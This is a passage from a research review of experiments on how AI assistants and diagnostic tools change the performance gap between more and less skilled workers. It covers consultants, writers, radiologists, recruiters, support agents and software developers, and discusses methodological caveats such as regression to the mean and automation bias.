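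Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The comparison by skill is between AI users' scores on the main task and their own earlier scores on the baseline task, with no matching split for consultants who didn't have AI. Regression to the mean could therefore explain part of the difference. The effect could be large, because across all the consultants, an extra point on the baseline task went with only about 0.17 of a point more on the main one. (Most of them had AI for the main task, so scores may be more stable without it.) The lower half also started from a lower score, so the same gain in points is a larger percentage for them. GPT-4 clearly raised quality on average, but how much more it helped the weaker consultants is uncertain.

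The spread of scores gives another reason for caution. Scores varied more in the groups with AI than in the group without it, although they should have varied less if AI had pulled everyone towards the same level. The standard deviation of quality was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. With about 130 people in each group, the difference between 0.45 and 0.61 is unlikely to be chance. The initially weaker consultants may still have caught up with the initially stronger ones, but some new difference must have emerged among the people with AI, and a likely one is how well they used it.

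The other 373 consultants got the task outside the frontier. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss their significance.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
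| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI were wrong more often, but their recommendations were more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have concluded that GPT-4 helped. Training seems to have increased errors further, although the difference between the AI groups with and without training is significant only at the 10% level. The training, which taught people to write better prompts, may have led them to trust the answers more without helping them spot bad ones.

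This task comes close to measuring c in the model of right and wrong advice, which is the chance that a user reaches the right answer when the tool is wrong. About two-thirds of these consultants reached the right answer. The model predicts that the skill gap will be widest in such cases, but the main results don't compare the effect of AI on stronger and weaker consultants on this task. Consultants who had solved the baseline case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main one, but that figure pools people with and without AI. The experiment therefore shows that a tool can do harm on a task beyond its ability, but not that it widens the skill gap when it does. The result is also weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023.

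### Why an education gap narrowed but may not have closed

The Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues has the cleanest comparison by ability, because it grouped people by education instead of by one noisy score and gave the assistant to only some people in each group. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a short report, work out what had gone wrong and reply with a solution. The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, already had the report loaded.

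As described earlier, the education gap fell from 0.548 to 0.139 SD. It narrowed in both parts of the score, the content of the reply and the quality of the writing, so the assistant improved more than people's prose. With the assistant, the two groups were also almost equally good at finding the root cause of the problem. Access to the assistant mattered more than education in this task, since less educated people with it scored about 0.7 SD higher than more educated people without it.

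A language model, GPT-5-mini, did the grading, which is a possible weakness. If it favoured text written by another model, it would have inflated the marks of participants who pasted in the assistant's reply, which less educated participants did more often. Two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant, and their marks agreed closely with the model's. About 13% of the people who were supposed to work without AI seem to have used it anyway, which would make the measured benefits of access too small.

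The chat logs help explain why the gap narrowed. The two education groups used the assistant about equally. People in both groups sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with around 61% of the parts of the task, and about two-thirds of users asked it to draft the reply. Someone with little schooling could therefore get most of the help the assistant could give just by asking.

More educated users handled the assistant somewhat better. They gave it more detailed guidance on how to think through the problem (by 0.174 SD) and were about 7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the assistant's text whole, while more educated users more often paraphrased it or mixed it with their own writing. Cruces and colleagues suggest that these differences explain why the gap didn't disappear.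 They may be right, but the differences are modest, people chose how to use the assistant, and the remaining gap may be due to chance.

Everyone then answered questions without AI, which tested whether participants who had used the assistant had merely delegated the work. If they had, they should have struggled to explain a problem they had never really thought about. Instead, they scored higher on average than participants who had not used it, by 0.171 SD among the less educated and by 0.071 SD among the more educated, although the second difference could be chance.

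The average combines very different results for different users. Cruces and colleagues divided the people with access by how much of the task they asked the assistant to help with, and by whether they spent more or less time on it than the typical participant. Among those who asked for a lot of help, faster and slower participants got nearly the same score on the business task. On the later questions, the slower group scored 0.732 SD above people who had neither asked for much help nor spent much time, while the faster group scored only 0.065 SD above them. Taking more time with the assistant's answer may help people understand it, or more careful people may both take longer and remember more. The researchers adjusted for education, age, gender and work experience, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation.

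### When people have to do something with the answer

The gap narrowed most in experiments where people could hand in the AI's draft as the finished work. In some trials where they couldn't, more able or experienced people gained more. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Roldan that found this in a university debating competition. This may be because debaters have to choose, remember and defend their arguments and can't just paste in an answer. Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, describes an internal evaluation at Google by Paradis and colleagues that found larger effects for more experienced developers. Imas attributes this to the judgement, gained through experience, that developers need to check AI-generated code and fit it into what already exists.

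In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except a language model. Everyone then sat an exam and could bring one page of notes. Students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 56% on average, compared with 48% for the rest.

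Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low grades, and prior knowledge of the subject made no significant difference either. The gains went to students with what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the skill of writing clear prompts, checking the answers and refining them. Beginners could gain more than advanced students, but only if they had this skill. If that is right, ChatGPT would widen the gap between students who are more and less skilled with AI, and a study that compared students only by grades would miss it.

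The evidence for this result is thin. The difference by prior knowledge was not significant (p = 0.2), but with so few students there could still be a fairly large one, and the paper's exploratory analysis suggests there may be. Among students without ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start improved most, as one would expect. Among students with ChatGPT, the gains were more even, and those who knew very little got no obvious extra benefit from it. This would mean that studying without ChatGPT narrowed the gap in knowledge more than studying with it.

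It is also unclear what the measure of skill with AI captured. Anand and Idan list it among students' self-ratings from before the experiment, but elsewhere they write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it. Students who scored higher on it also tended to do better on the first exam (a correlation of 0.46), so it partly measures knowledge. Skill and knowledge are harder to separate here because the students were learning about language models, and those who are good at using them have a head start. Finally, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only 9 from the group with it, so the two groups that sat the final exam were no longer randomly assigned.

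A larger trial gives the idea some support. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues studied 673 apprentices in their final year of IT training at twelve German vocational schools. After a baseline task, the apprentices did one task from their curriculum and two that normally require more advanced training. A randomly chosen group had ChatGPT Pro, and the others had no internet access, as in their official exams. ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points depending on the task, roughly doubling them. The gains were generally larger among apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median, and being able to use AI effectively mattered more than understanding how it works. The gains didn't differ systematically by apprentices' schooling before training.

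This seems to conflict with the Argentine result, where education made a large difference to the gain. One possible reason is that the apprentices had all followed the same national curriculum for similar jobs, so earlier schooling may have affected their skills less than it affected those of the Argentine adults. In both trials, ChatGPT or a similar assistant helped people with work they had not trained for. The German apprentices gained 26 to 31 points on tasks beyond their curriculum and became more likely to attempt the hardest tasks. Brosch and colleagues also found that gains tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices did worst without AI, but this comparison between tasks doesn't show that the weakest apprentices gained most.

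AI's help is limited when a task is far from a worker's own expertise. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 workers at IG Group, a derivatives trader. AI made it easier for marketing specialists and software developers to take on work outside their usual roles, but it didn't make novices into experts. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues also studied people working outside their own field, giving data-science tasks to consultants.

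If skill with AI becomes a source of inequality, it may be easier to teach than the skills the tool replaces. Anand and Idan gave some beginners a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for other beginners with ChatGPT, and their scores were closer together. The roadmap seemed to help most where skill with AI was low, whereas an extra hour of study a day made no difference. Both findings about the roadmap are only significant at the 10% level. The BCG result is a reason not to expect too much of training in general, because the group trained in prompting did worst on the task that GPT-4 got wrong.

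### Counting the results

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) reviews 45 studies of people using generative AI for real work tasks. Of the 26 that compared gains by skill or experience, 16 (62%) found that less skilled or less experienced people gained most, which narrows the gap. Another 6 found that who gained most depended on the outcome, and 4 found either that high performers gained most or that everyone gained equally.

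This count of conclusions doesn't estimate how much the gap shrinks. It gives every study equal weight, whether it was a small online experiment or a rollout to thousands of workers, and whether the gap shrank by a tenth or by three-quarters. The collection also mixes randomised experiments with studies that compared users and non-users in other ways. Some experiments fit more than one category, such as the British trial by Haslberger and colleagues, in which the gap narrowed within occupations but not between education groups. The 16 studies that found convergence used different measures of ability, so some of them could have the same problem as the BCG figures.

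Selective publication could also bias the count. Coupé and Wu found signs of it in estimates of AI's average effect on productivity, where less precise studies tended to report larger gains. One standard correction reduces their estimate of the average gain from about 17% to 7%, while another leaves it at 17%. They didn't run a similar check on the results by ability. But 19 of the 45 papers didn't report who benefited, and researchers may be more likely to report a difference between groups when it is striking.

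### What a set task leaves out

Noy and Zhang point out that their writing tasks suited ChatGPT because they needed clear, fairly generic text and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, participants who were using ChatGPT in their own jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it didn't have enough information about their customers or products. Experienced staff tend to have more of this knowledge, so the gap between them and newcomers could narrow less at work than it did in the experiment.

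Most of the experiments also lasted no more than a few hours. That is too short for people to learn an assistant's weaknesses, stop checking its work or lose skills through lack of practice, so these experiments can't test the long-run predictions of the theory of effort.

The researchers also determined who used the tool, by giving it to a random group and encouraging them to try it, which most did. In the Argentine experiment, 84% of people with access used the assistant, with little difference between education groups. Imas argues that the equalising result holds only when people use the tool and have a well-defined task that it can do. The first condition matters a lot in the Argentine experiment. If only the more educated group had had access, their lead would have been about 1.38 SD, two and a half times the gap without AI. The second condition is not met when people choose their own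 problems, as they did in a Kenyan trial where weaker entrepreneurs fell further behind.

It is also unclear whose performance the scores measure when participants submit an AI assistant's draft almost unchanged. Researchers can check by grading the tool's own output alongside the participants' work, as Noy and Zhang did. If users do no better than the tool alone, as in that experiment, the gap has narrowed because people stopped doing the part of the work in which they differed.

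## Experiments with diagnostic and predictive advice

A professional who gets a diagnosis or a score from a tool usually has their own opinion as well, and must decide how much weight to give each. In many trials, less experienced people gained most from such advice, much as weaker writers gained most from ChatGPT. But a large study of radiologists found no reliable link between skill and benefit, and wrong advice tended to harm the least experienced most.

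### 140 radiologists and an older tool

Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists and the AI each gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib. In one design, 107 radiologists each read 30 cases with the AI's predictions and 30 different cases without them. In the other, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases four times, with and without the AI and with and without the patient's history, taking two-week breaks to limit what they remembered. The researchers measured error as the distance from the average opinion of five chest specialists.

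The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI before predicted who benefited.

Low baseline skill didn't reliably predict benefit either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about 0.31 points of benefit. As described earlier, this was mostly regression to the mean, and the link wasn't significant when they measured skill and benefit on separate cases. The better radiologists were still better when everyone had AI.

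Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists in the public data from the experiment, and counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. AI raised average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.34 points less, which is a large difference relative to the average gain. The difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.052), but AI may still have helped weaker radiologists slightly more.

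The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points, although such large mistakes were rare. Predictions that were too high did more harm than those that were too low by the same amount. These comparisons pool radiologists of all abilities, so they don't show whether the better ones were harder to mislead.

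The tool was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019. It gave probabilities without explaining them or marking the suspicious area on the X-ray. The study is good evidence about that kind of tool, but newer ones are more capable and present their advice differently.

### Larger gains for novices in newer trials

In several trials, newer tools clearly narrowed the skill gap. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 points and senior pathologists' by 4.4 points. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found that chest X-ray reports filled in beforehand by AI raised novices' accuracy to that of more experienced readers.

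Two mammography trials show how much the size of the effect can vary. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) scored six radiologists on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common categories equally. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compared consultants in Singapore with junior and senior residents, who are still training as specialists. The table also includes a 2026 trial on brain scans.

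| Trial | Least experienced | Most experienced | Gap in points | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, six radiologists | 36.5 → 52.5 | 51.1 → 55.0 | 14.6 → 2.5 | 83% |
| Brain MRI | 43.2 → 62.6 | 83.1 → 87.5 | 39.9 → 24.9 | 38% |
| Mammograms, Singapore | 75.8 → 78.9 | 82.3 → 83.9 | 6.5 → 5.0 | 23% |

In Singapore, the senior residents gained most (4.3 points), not the juniors (3.1 points), so benefit doesn't always fall steadily with experience.

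The brain MRI trial by Schramm and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1. According to *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the 12 participants were four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four residents in neurology or neurosurgery with no formal radiology training. Each read 40 scans, wrote a description of what they saw, and listed the three most likely diagnoses. The model then suggested diagnoses based on that description, and the readers could revise their lists. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis.

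The neurology and neurosurgery residents gained 19.4 points and the radiology residents 14.7. The neuroradiologists gained only 4.4, which could be due to chance. *The Expertise Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a statistically significant decline in benefit with experience. However, the neuroradiologists had less room to improve. The suggestions removed about 34% of the neurology and neurosurgery residents' errors, 37% of the radiology residents' and 26% of the neuroradiologists'. By that measure, the three groups' gains were much more similar. The study also seems to have had no group that revised its answers without suggestions, so some of the gains may come from taking a second look at the case.

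The three language models in the study gave more accurate advice to the neuroradiologists, who needed it least. The models found the right diagnosis in 79% to 84% of cases from the neuroradiologists' descriptions, which were more correct and complete, but in only 63% to 67% from descriptions by residents without radiology training. A tool that depends on the user's own account of a problem can therefore preserve part of the skill gap, even if everyone trusts it equally.

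All these trials had few readers in each group. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many had only one reader at a given level of experience. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection studies, sensitivity (the share of nodules found) rose by 17.4 points among junior readers and 11 points among senior ones. The meta-analysis warns against treating this as evidence that juniors benefit more, because the senior figure comes from a single study and the studies define "junior" differently.

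It is hard to say how much of the contrast with Yu and colleagues' result is due to better tools, because some of the newer trials also compared trainees with specialists, whereas everyone in the older study was a radiologist. The brain MRI trial had a 40-point gap to close, and a study of people with more similar training would probably have found less convergence even with the same tool.

### People who know they are weak

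Experience and accuracy may be poor predictors because people also need to know how good they are. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured calibration separately from ability in an experiment with 732 American adults.

Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were over 21, and none were close to 21. A randomly chosen 493 participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and the other participants saw no AI estimates. The researchers told the 493 that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. It was as accurate as the top 6% of people working alone. Each participant's chance of a $5 bonus depended on one randomly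 chosen answer, under a rule that gave them the best chance if they reported what they believed.

These probabilities are used to measure both ability and calibration. An answer of 80% means the participant is 80% confident that the person is over 21, and an answer of 30% means the participant is 70% confident that the person is under 21. Ability is the share of photographs on which the participant's answer was on the right side of 50%. Calibration depends on the gap between average confidence and that share, so someone who is 75% confident on average but right 65% of the time is 10 points overconfident. About four-fifths of participants were overconfident. Caplin and colleagues measured both traits on photographs that participants judged without AI, and measured the effect of AI on other photographs, which guards against regression to the mean.

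AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The following estimates come from the paper's regression, where "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| Gain from AI, in points | Low calibration | High calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| High ability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

People with low ability had more errors to correct, and those who knew their ability was low were more willing to defer to the AI. In the averaging model, novices who overestimate their own precision benefit less from the tool. In the earlier example, a novice with a precision of 1 should give 80% of the weight to a tool with a precision of 4. If they wrongly believe they are as precise as the tool, they will give it only 50%. Their error variance then falls to 0.31 instead of 0.2, and the tool closes 75% of the gap with the expert instead of 90%.

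Low-ability participants in the experiment also tended to be less well calibrated, so the people with most to gain were often the least likely to take the advice. To estimate how much this limited the narrowing of the skill gap, Caplin and colleagues compared participants at the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted accuracy. The gap between them was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it, a fall of 34%. They estimate that if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, the gap with AI would have been 2.30 points, a fall of 61%. Perfect calibration without AI would have made almost no difference (5.80 points).

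The 61% is a projection from differences between people, and nobody in the experiment received calibration training. Well-calibrated people may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, although the result held when they accounted for scores on a reasoning test. Earlier research they cite found that short courses can improve calibration, but it remains to be shown that people who take one then use AI better.

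It is also unclear how much of the result comes from self-knowledge and how much from lower confidence. Since most participants were overconfident, the better calibrated ones were mostly less confident, and lower confidence helps when the tool is better than 94% of people. But Caplin and colleagues found that less confident participants lost out more when the AI was wrong, while more confident ones lost out more when it was right. Overconfident participants might have lost little by ignoring a much weaker tool.

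Martin, a co-author of that paper, found a similar pattern among the 227 radiologists. Among radiologists of equal accuracy, those whose calibration was one SD better gained 0.49 points more from AI. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one SD lower gained 0.69 points more, twice the difference found when calibration was left out. This suggests one reason why Yu and colleagues saw no clear link between skill and benefit. Weaker radiologists had more to gain, but they also tended to be worse at judging their own accuracy, and the two effects partly cancelled out. The evidence is tentative, because neither link was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists and calibration on its own did not predict how much radiologists gained.

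### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects people from bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

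| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the most and least experienced radiologists was 2.6 points when the advice was right and 25.7 points when it was wrong. The accuracy formula predicts this pattern if people differ mainly in their ability to catch mistakes. Even the very experienced radiologists did far worse with wrong advice, so experience reduced automation bias without removing it.

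The results don't show whether such a tool would widen the gap overall, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. The overall effect depends on the size of the unaided gap and how often the tool is right. These figures imply that the tool would narrow a 10-point gap if it were right more than about 68% of the time, and a 5-point gap if it were right more than about 90% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

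*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readers of different experience levels with and without AI, though it tested only nine readers. In some of the scans, the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery of the brain). Without AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers each rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time. With AI, the figure stayed at 63% for the very experienced readers but fell to 23% for the inexperienced, so the wrong advice created a 40-point gap between the two groups.

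In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right, almost as much as the 13.4 points for participants overall. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, twice the overall fall of 4.8. If students gain less from good advice and lose more from bad, a tool will leave them further behind however accurate it is, which did not happen in most of the imaging trials.

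Real tools can mislead specialists as well. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study in which 10 mammography readers used a commercial tool. On cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less intently. But when the tool marked healthy cases as suspicious, readers correctly cleared more of them than they had without it.

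Language models add another difficulty because their suggestions come with reasons. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on 10 readers who diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from ChatGPT models. When a model's argument was better, readers rejected fewer of its correct suggestions but accepted more of its incorrect ones. More expert readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and expertise protected them better than confidence did.

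### Recruiters with a better tool

The accuracy of a tool can also affect how hard people check it, as the theory of effort predicts. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, picking those who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each had a correct answer. The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. The instructions stated the tool's accuracy, and recruiters could test the tool on eight practice cases.

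The weaker tool made recruiters work harder. Those with the 75% tool spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 20 seconds for those without AI and 19 for those with the better, 85% tool.

Dell'Acqua concludes that a worse tool can lead to better decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on time. Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The 75% tool raised this by 3.1 points and the 85% tool by 2.1, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a scale that also gave credit for being confident when right, the worse tool's advantage was clearer but still borderline (p = 0.06).

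Recruiters with the better tool, which was 85% accurate, were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done much better by following it on every application. They overrode it in about a quarter of cases, and their overrides must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Too much trust in the tool therefore doesn't fully explain their results. If they had stopped paying close attention, as Dell'Acqua argues, they may have chosen the wrong cases to override as a result.

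### Why the results are more mixed than for writing

In the writing experiments, the gap narrowed mainly because people handed in the assistant's text. Users of a diagnostic tool can copy its answer too, but they usually combine it with their own opinion, often badly. In the age-guessing experiment, participants gave a probability within a percentage point of the AI's only 6% of the time. If they had all copied the AI's answer, the accuracy gap would have disappeared and 68% of them would have scored higher.

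If this explains the mixed results, the gap should close most where novices end up about as accurate as the tool itself. The mammography trial with six radiologists fits this prediction, as junior radiologists scored 52.5 with AI, the tool alone scored 52.9, and 83% of the gap closed. In the brain MRI trial, the residents without radiology training also came close to the accuracy the models achieved from these residents' descriptions, but more of the gap remained because the specialists' descriptions produced better advice. On the chest X-rays, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and gained almost nothing on average, so there was little convergence.

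The other part of the explanation is that a diagnosis can be plainly wrong, whereas a generic press release usually earns a passable grade. A tool should therefore narrow the gap more when it is right more often. Dell'Acqua tested this directly by varying accuracy at random. The figures below are approximate because each is the accuracy of recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of a tool.

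| Tool | Less experienced recruiters | More experienced recruiters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 73.2% | 3.3 |
| Right 75% of the time | 70.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Right 85% of the time | 72.4% | 74.2% | 1.8 |
| Right almost always | 86.7% | 84.1% | −2.6 |

The gap between more and less experienced recruiters grew with the least accurate tool and shrank with the better one. It reversed with the near-perfect tool because experienced recruiters were more likely to override its advice. This pattern matches the prediction, but only about 28% of the recruiters were in the less experienced group, and none of the three changes is large enough to rule out chance.

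## Generative assistants introduced into firms

When a firm gives its staff an assistant, they use it for months in their work with real customers and products. In the best-known study, of customer-support agents, the skill gap narrowed because the weakest agents improved most and the best hardly changed. The evidence on software developers is less clear, partly because many no longer want to work without AI, so researchers have too few people for a comparison group.

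### Customer-support agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large business software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered questions from owners of small American businesses. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The company sent each customer to whichever agent was free, so the best agents didn't get harder problems.

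The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It followed the chat and suggested replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. The suggestions were visible only to the agent, who could use, edit or ignore them. The assistant suggested nothing on topics where it had too little training data.

Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two people could teach it. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to training at once, so colleagues in the same office got the assistant at different times. On average, the share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

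These delays gave the researchers a comparison group. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. But the first group had been resolving 2.0 before they got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's output with the change over the same months among agents without access, and adjusted for agents improving with time in the job. By this measure, the assistant added 0.30 problems an hour, or about 15%, which is less than half of the 0.8 difference between the two groups.

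Managers chose who got the assistant first, and if they picked agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimate is too high. A check based on the date when an agent's team first got access, instead of the agent's own date, gave a larger gain of 0.55. The company also ran a small pilot that randomly assigned about 50 agents, with similar results. But the researchers had no records of the pilot's control group, so they compared the agents who got the assistant with everyone who didn't.

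Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking agents each month against others at the same employer on speed, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction. They averaged the three rankings over three months and divided agents into fifths.

| Agents | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Lowest-skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Highest-skilled fifth | No significant change |
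| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

The weakest fifth of agents solved 0.5 more problems an hour with the assistant, a gain of 36%. This implies a rise from about 1.4 to about 1.9, close to the average of 2.0 for agents who had not yet received it. *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports a gain of about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. An earlier draft put their gain at 34% and the average gain for all agents at 14%.

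Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern, because the researchers ranked agents just before they got the assistant. Averaging over three months reduces the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the output of the best third of agents kept rising afterwards, when it should have fallen if those agents had merely been lucky. But output was rising at every skill level, which could have hidden a drift back towards the average.

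An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba deals with this problem better, because the company randomly chose which customer-service agents got an assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that agents with low customer ratings before the experiment improved their ratings most, and that weaker agents also accounted for most of the time saved on chats. These results support the earlier study's main finding with a different tool and workforce.

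With the assistant, the top fifth of agents at the American company resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's replies may have distracted these agents, or that the agents may have accepted an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. A small part of the narrowing in quality therefore came from the best agents doing worse.

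New agents also learned the job faster with the assistant. Both groups initially solved about 1.8 problems an hour. Agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. Agents who got it in their fifth month improved slowly until then and quickly afterwards. On many measures, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

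These learning curves may partly reflect turnover, which is around 60% a year in this industry. If the weakest agents quit first, average output would rise with experience even if nobody learned anything. The 15% estimate avoids this problem because it compares agents with their own earlier output.

### How the best agents' habits could spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant passes on the habits of the best agents. Its makers trained the model on past chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. For example, good agents tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, which takes time at first but stops them from solving the wrong problem. They might struggle to write down rules for when to ask, but a model can learn the pattern from examples. On this account, the best agents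 gained little because the suggestions resembled what they already did.

The data on use fit this explanation. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and the rate was similar at all skill levels, so weaker agents gained more from about the same amount of use. Output rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. That difference may overstate the benefit of following suggestions, since the agents who found the assistant most useful had the most reason to follow it.

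The researchers also compared what agents wrote, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical meaning. The similarity between strong and weak agents' messages stayed at about 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it. This rise is larger than it seems, because even strong agents' own messages from before and after the rollout had a similarity of only 0.67. The weaker agents' writing changed more than the stronger agents' did.

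This could mean that weaker agents were picking up better habits or that everyone was pasting in the same suggestions. Technical faults help distinguish the two explanations because they sometimes cut off the suggestions for a few minutes or hours. Agents who had only been copying should have returned to their old speed during these outages.

During outages of the assistant, agents still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than they had before the rollout. They were hardly any faster in an outage one month after getting the assistant, but clearly faster after three months. Only agents who had followed its advice closely from the start showed this improvement, which suggests that they learned by trying the advice and seeing how customers reacted.

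Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, so agents seem to have gained more without it than with it, which learning alone can't easily explain. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and customers may have had easier problems at those times. The data also show only how long these chats took, not whether agents solved the problems. The study grouped agents by how closely they followed the suggestions, not by skill, so the outages don't show whether weaker agents' unaided skill caught up with that of stronger ones.

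The assistant helped most with problems that an agent had rarely seen but that were common enough in the training data. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most routine topics, such as payroll and account access, by 14% for moderately rare topics, and by 11% for the rarest. Among topics equally common overall, it shortened chats by 15% on those an agent had handled least and by 10% on those the agent had handled most. This supports the idea that the assistant substitutes for experience.

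Some of the gain may have come from better English. A language model rated agents' messages as more fluent once they had the assistant, and the improvement was larger in the Philippines than in the United States. Agents with weaker English could have become faster without getting better at diagnosing faults.

### Software developers at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random group of its software developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. Across all 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks.

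According to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and also gained more from it. Both differences tend to narrow the gap, and the difference in adoption could do so even if the tool were equally useful to everyone. Suppose that Copilot raises any user's output by 20%, and that 80% of junior developers but only 50% of senior ones use it. Giving everyone access would then raise average output by 16% among juniors and 10% among seniors. An employer who wanted seniors to benefit as much would need to persuade more of them to use it.

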